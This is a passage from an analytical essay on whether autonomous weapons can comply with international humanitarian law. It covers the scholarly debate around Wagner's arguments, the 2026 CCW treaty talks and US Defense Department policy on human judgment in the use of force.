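Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with an ideal machine, the opposite of the mistake he criticizes. They call the belief that autonomous weapons will morally outperform soldiers "an article of faith". They agree that people are flawed, but argue that the law already accounts for this because states wrote it for fallible human beings.

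They particularly criticize two of his figures. The first, an accuracy of 94.78 percent in sorting photographs into a thousand categories, comes from a company whose system classifies consumer goods. The second, a certainty of nearly 95 percent in recognizing certain types of weapon, comes from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels.

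Even if the second figure held in war, most of the people a system flagged as armed could be unarmed. Suppose it correctly classifies 95 percent of armed people and 95 percent of unarmed people in a town where 10 people in every 1,000 carry a gun. For every 1,000 people, it would flag nine or ten of the armed ones and about 50 of the 990 unarmed ones, so about five out of six people flagged would have no gun. Heller himself lists neglecting such base rates among the errors soldiers make.

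Machine recognition has nevertheless improved. Wood writes that machines can already identify uniforms about as well as soldiers can, and that some existing autonomous platforms recognize gestures of surrender. Schwarz and Renic point to problems with bad weather, poor images and violent behaviour that resembles harmless behaviour. The research they cite dates from 2020 and 2024, so it is weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

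None of these results comes from a test of legal judgment. A good test would show soldiers and AI systems the same footage, such as the boys running towards the gate, and compare their answers with those of a panel of lawyers. It would also need cases like the brickworks, where everyone agrees on the facts but not on what is excessive.

Better machine recognition weakens only the technical step in Wagner's argument. If machines could reliably interpret a whole scene, armies could lawfully use autonomous weapons in more places than he allowed. But the rules would still require qualitative judgment, and no person would judge the particular attack when the weapon fires.

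### The freedom not to fire

Shany and Shereshevsky assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons comply with IHL as well as soldiers do, or better, and explain why that last point might still matter. They object that IHL permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never requires it, so a soldier can always decide not to shoot.

They illustrate this with George Orwell's story from the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He was a lawful target, but Orwell didn't shoot, partly because a man holding up his trousers looked to him like a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist". An autonomous weapon that correctly classified the man as a combatant would have fired.

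The argument does not depend on soldiers being kind. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that anger and cruelty also affect what soldiers do. They value the possibility that a soldier will spare someone, even on a whim, and they connect that possibility to human dignity. They also fear that autonomous weapons would always use all the force the law allows against every lawful target, whereas human armies leave many lawful targets alone.

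That fear seems overstated, because a commander can order restraint in advance. An army could program its weapons to ignore soldiers who are bathing or running away, just as it can give its troops rules of engagement stricter than the law. But this would be a general policy, whereas Orwell made a decision about one man who was holding up his trousers, a detail nobody would have thought to write a rule about.

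Much of modern war already leaves little room for attackers to choose to spare someone. Heller points out that the crew of a bomber at 25,000 feet never sees the people it kills. The freedom to spare a person matters most when the attacker can see them, as a rifleman can and a drone operator sometimes can. Replacing riflemen and drone operators with autonomous weapons would remove more of that freedom than replacing cruise missiles would.

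Shany and Shereshevsky accept that their objection could be outweighed if autonomous weapons dramatically reduced suffering in war. They also think the objection would be weaker if engineers built weapons that sometimes held back as people do, but they see few signs that states plan to build such weapons.

Their argument gives a reason for what Wagner mostly assumed, that a person should decide at the time of the attack. But the reason is moral and does not directly create a legal duty. A rule that leaves soldiers free not to fire does not by itself require an army to have a soldier make the decision. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge the difficulty of finding an IHL rule that explicitly requires human control. They look for a basis for this requirement in the general principle of humanity and, with more confidence, in human rights law.

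## What the article recommends and its place in the debate over a ban

Wagner's political objection to autonomous weapons would remain even if machines learned to apply the rules on attack perfectly. He argues that the weapons change the risks a government weighs when it decides whether to start or continue a war. If fewer of its own soldiers will die, the decision becomes "politically more palatable", as he writes in the 2014 abstract. In the 2012 chapter he ties this to public opinion, because soldiers' deaths strongly affect how long people will support a war, at least in democracies. He expected autonomous weapons to weaken that restraint considerably over time, though probably not to remove it.

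Wagner's evidence comes from drones. He mentions reports that commanders launched attacks they would not have risked with their own soldiers, and cites a 2008 paper by the philosopher Peter Asaro, *How Just Could a Robot War Be?*. He also mentions a worry that distance makes operators more willing to attack. None of this evidence measures whether countries with drones fight more or longer wars.

IHL does not solve this problem because its rules apply to each attack separately and bind both sides equally, whoever started the war. If a new weapon halves the civilian deaths in each strike, but the government that owns it orders three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by half, even though every strike may be proportionate.

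Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, but he points out that it applies to most modern weapons. Bombers and cruise missiles also let a country attack at little risk to its own people. A drone operator thousands of miles away is already safe, so replacing him with software saves no lives on his side. Autonomous weapons would do more to make war easier on the ground, where armies still need infantry to search villages and hold towns. But machines that searched villages would face situations like the kirpan scene, and these are the weapons Wagner thinks furthest from being lawful.

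Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, object that the argument would mean withholding protection from soldiers and civilians to discipline political leaders. Fear of casualties can also stop a government from doing something worthwhile. Belgium, for example, withdrew its peacekeepers from Rwanda in 1994, early in the genocide, after Rwandan soldiers killed ten of them.

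### A condition on deployment

Wagner recommends that states not deploy a fully autonomous system until the country developing it has confirmed that it meets the requirements of international law. That country must also have answered the ethical and political questions "in ways that would generally be supported by the international community".

Wagner's recommendation is milder than a ban. Governments could still research, build and test the weapons, and one system could pass while another failed. The government that wants the weapon would also decide whether it has passed. For states that have joined Additional Protocol I, the legal half of the recommendation adds little, because Article 36 already obliges them to review new weapons. Article 36 is wider in one respect, since it covers states that buy a weapon as well as those that develop it. Wagner's recommendation adds a demand for ethical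 and political answers that other countries would accept. He doesn't specify how many countries would have to agree, or who would ask them.

Human Rights Watch went much further than Wagner, calling in *Losing Humanity* for a treaty to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in 2013, took up the demand. Such a treaty would require a state to give up a fully autonomous weapon even if the state had proved it lawful in every test, whereas Wagner would allow its deployment if the ethical and political questions were answered well enough.

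Wagner's proposal is closer to the one made by Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Heyns urged states to declare national moratoria until they had agreed on an international framework. But Heyns's moratorium would also have stopped testing and production, and no government could have ended it by approving its own weapon.

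Anderson and Waxman oppose a ban in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They argue that the existing rules are an adequate basis for regulation and that states should work out detailed standards as the technology develops. They expect weapons to become autonomous in small steps, which would make it hard to say at what point a weapon becomes prohibited. They also fear that a ban would rule out weapons that might spare civilians.

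Wagner agrees with part of this. He too expected gradual development, and his legal test uses only existing law. Both sides can use his conclusion that this law already keeps autonomous weapons out of most places. Campaigners can cite it as evidence that the weapons are unacceptable, and their opponents can ask why anyone needs a treaty against something already illegal. The best reply to the opponents is that lawyers still disagree about whether a limit that a commander sets before launch satisfies the rules, so each government can read the law to suit its own weapons.

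### Who has used the article

The campaign's website hosts a copy of Wagner's 2012 chapter, so campaigners evidently found it useful. His work is otherwise cited mostly in academic writing. Schmitt and Thurnher cite his 2011 article while arguing against him, and Heller quotes the 2014 article and includes Wagner among the critics he answers.

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, also cite the 2014 article in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019). They support a ban but advise campaigners to base their case mainly on human dignity rather than on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants, because engineers may one day solve that problem. Their advice gives campaigners good reason not to rely on the parts of Wagner's argument that he limited to current technology.

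The article appears to have few citations in UN, Red Cross and government papers, and there is no good evidence that it changed any state's position. It also came too late to start the diplomatic talks, which states agreed to in November 2013. By then, others had made similar arguments to larger audiences. Asaro had argued in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2012 that the law implicitly requires human judgment in decisions to kill, and his title included the phrase "dehumanization of lethal decision-making". Human Rights Watch had reached the press, and Heyns had addressed governments directly. A diplomat who now speaks of human judgment could have taken the idea from any of them.

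### The treaty talks

States have held these talks since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Much of the argument concerns "meaningful human control", a phrase that the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Supporters of the phrase mean that people must keep enough control over each use of force to judge it and answer for it. Judgment and accountability are Wagner's two legal concerns, but the phrase doesn't specify how much control is enough. Schmitt and Thurnher could say that a commander who sets the limits before a short mission has enough control. By Wagner's reasoning, that would be true only if almost nothing remained to be judged after launch.

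In 2023 the CCW's members told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The Netherlands, which chairs the group, revised a draft from session to session. The 2025 version used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines Wagner's preferred word with the campaigners'. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

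The experts agreed on a text on 5 September 2026. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP article in Arab News, said the text defined these weapons and was not yet public. Magnus Løvold of the advocacy group Lex International calls the report the experts adopted "heavily watered-down".

The CCW's Review Conference in Geneva that November had to decide what to do next. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. In a video message, he asked delegates for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed to begin negotiating.

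Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal became weaker. By Thursday evening, delegates were discussing a sentence under which the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

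Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text earlier in the week, but in his account only Russia refused the wording on the final night. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, likewise says that advocacy groups complained of obstruction "largely by Russia", while activists accused both countries of blocking stronger language.

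States now have until 2028 to work out a possible agreement, and they are not required to make it binding. The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block the result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

Support is much broader in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024, the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states voted for another, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such resolutions do not bind states, and a vote for more work is not necessarily a vote for a ban. Still, the votes suggest that a government deploying a fully autonomous weapon today would struggle to show the general international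 support that Wagner asks for.

The ICRC's proposal is the closest to Wagner's legal reasoning. Since 2021 it has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. These are nearly the same weapons that Wagner calls autonomous, since he doubts that a fully predictable system counts as one. The ICRC would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and restrict the others by type of target, duration and area of use. Those limits would still allow many of the uses that Schmitt and Crootof defend, such as attacks on radars within a set area. But the ICRC wants the limits in a treaty, and its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, repeated that call in August 2026, as The Irish Times reported in *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

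### United States policy

The US Department of Defense regulates its autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems"), which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the directive, designers must build each weapon so that its commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The department must also test the weapons, and senior officials must review certain autonomous systems before the military develops and fields them.

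As Wagner recommends, officials examine each system before deployment. Unlike his recommendation, the directive does not require them to ask what other countries think, and it rules out no class of weapon. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the revision, told reporters at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

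The word "appropriate" leaves much open. In June 2026 a department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive. But the text is looser. It sets conditions for weapons that select and engage targets without further human action, so a commander's judgment before launch may be enough. This is closer to Schmitt and Thurnher's position than to Wagner's.

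The policy may already have changed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum also calls for "controllable" AI, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This would help an operator stop a weapon that was making mistakes, but it does not require anyone to judge an attack before it happens. In mid-August the department, now the Department of War, still listed the 2023 version in its *DoW Issuances*. It is unclear whether the department met the September deadline.

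*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, notes that the memorandum also places accountability for the use of AI with the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Wagner likewise saw officers as the natural place to start in assigning responsibility, but holding them accountable would not by itself close the responsibility gap that worried him.

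Some members of Congress want firmer rules. As of June, the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would have barred the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it did not define those levels. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, came close to Wagner's political argument when he told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions to kill makes it "easier for you to go to war", though there is no sign that he took the idea from Wagner.

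The Pentagon is preparing to use unmanned weapons on a much larger scale. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. An internal memo of 30 November schedules the command to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Despite the command's name, many of these may be remotely operated drones, which Wagner would not class as autonomous. But if the military fields more of them than its operators can steer, it will have a practical reason to let software choose the targets.
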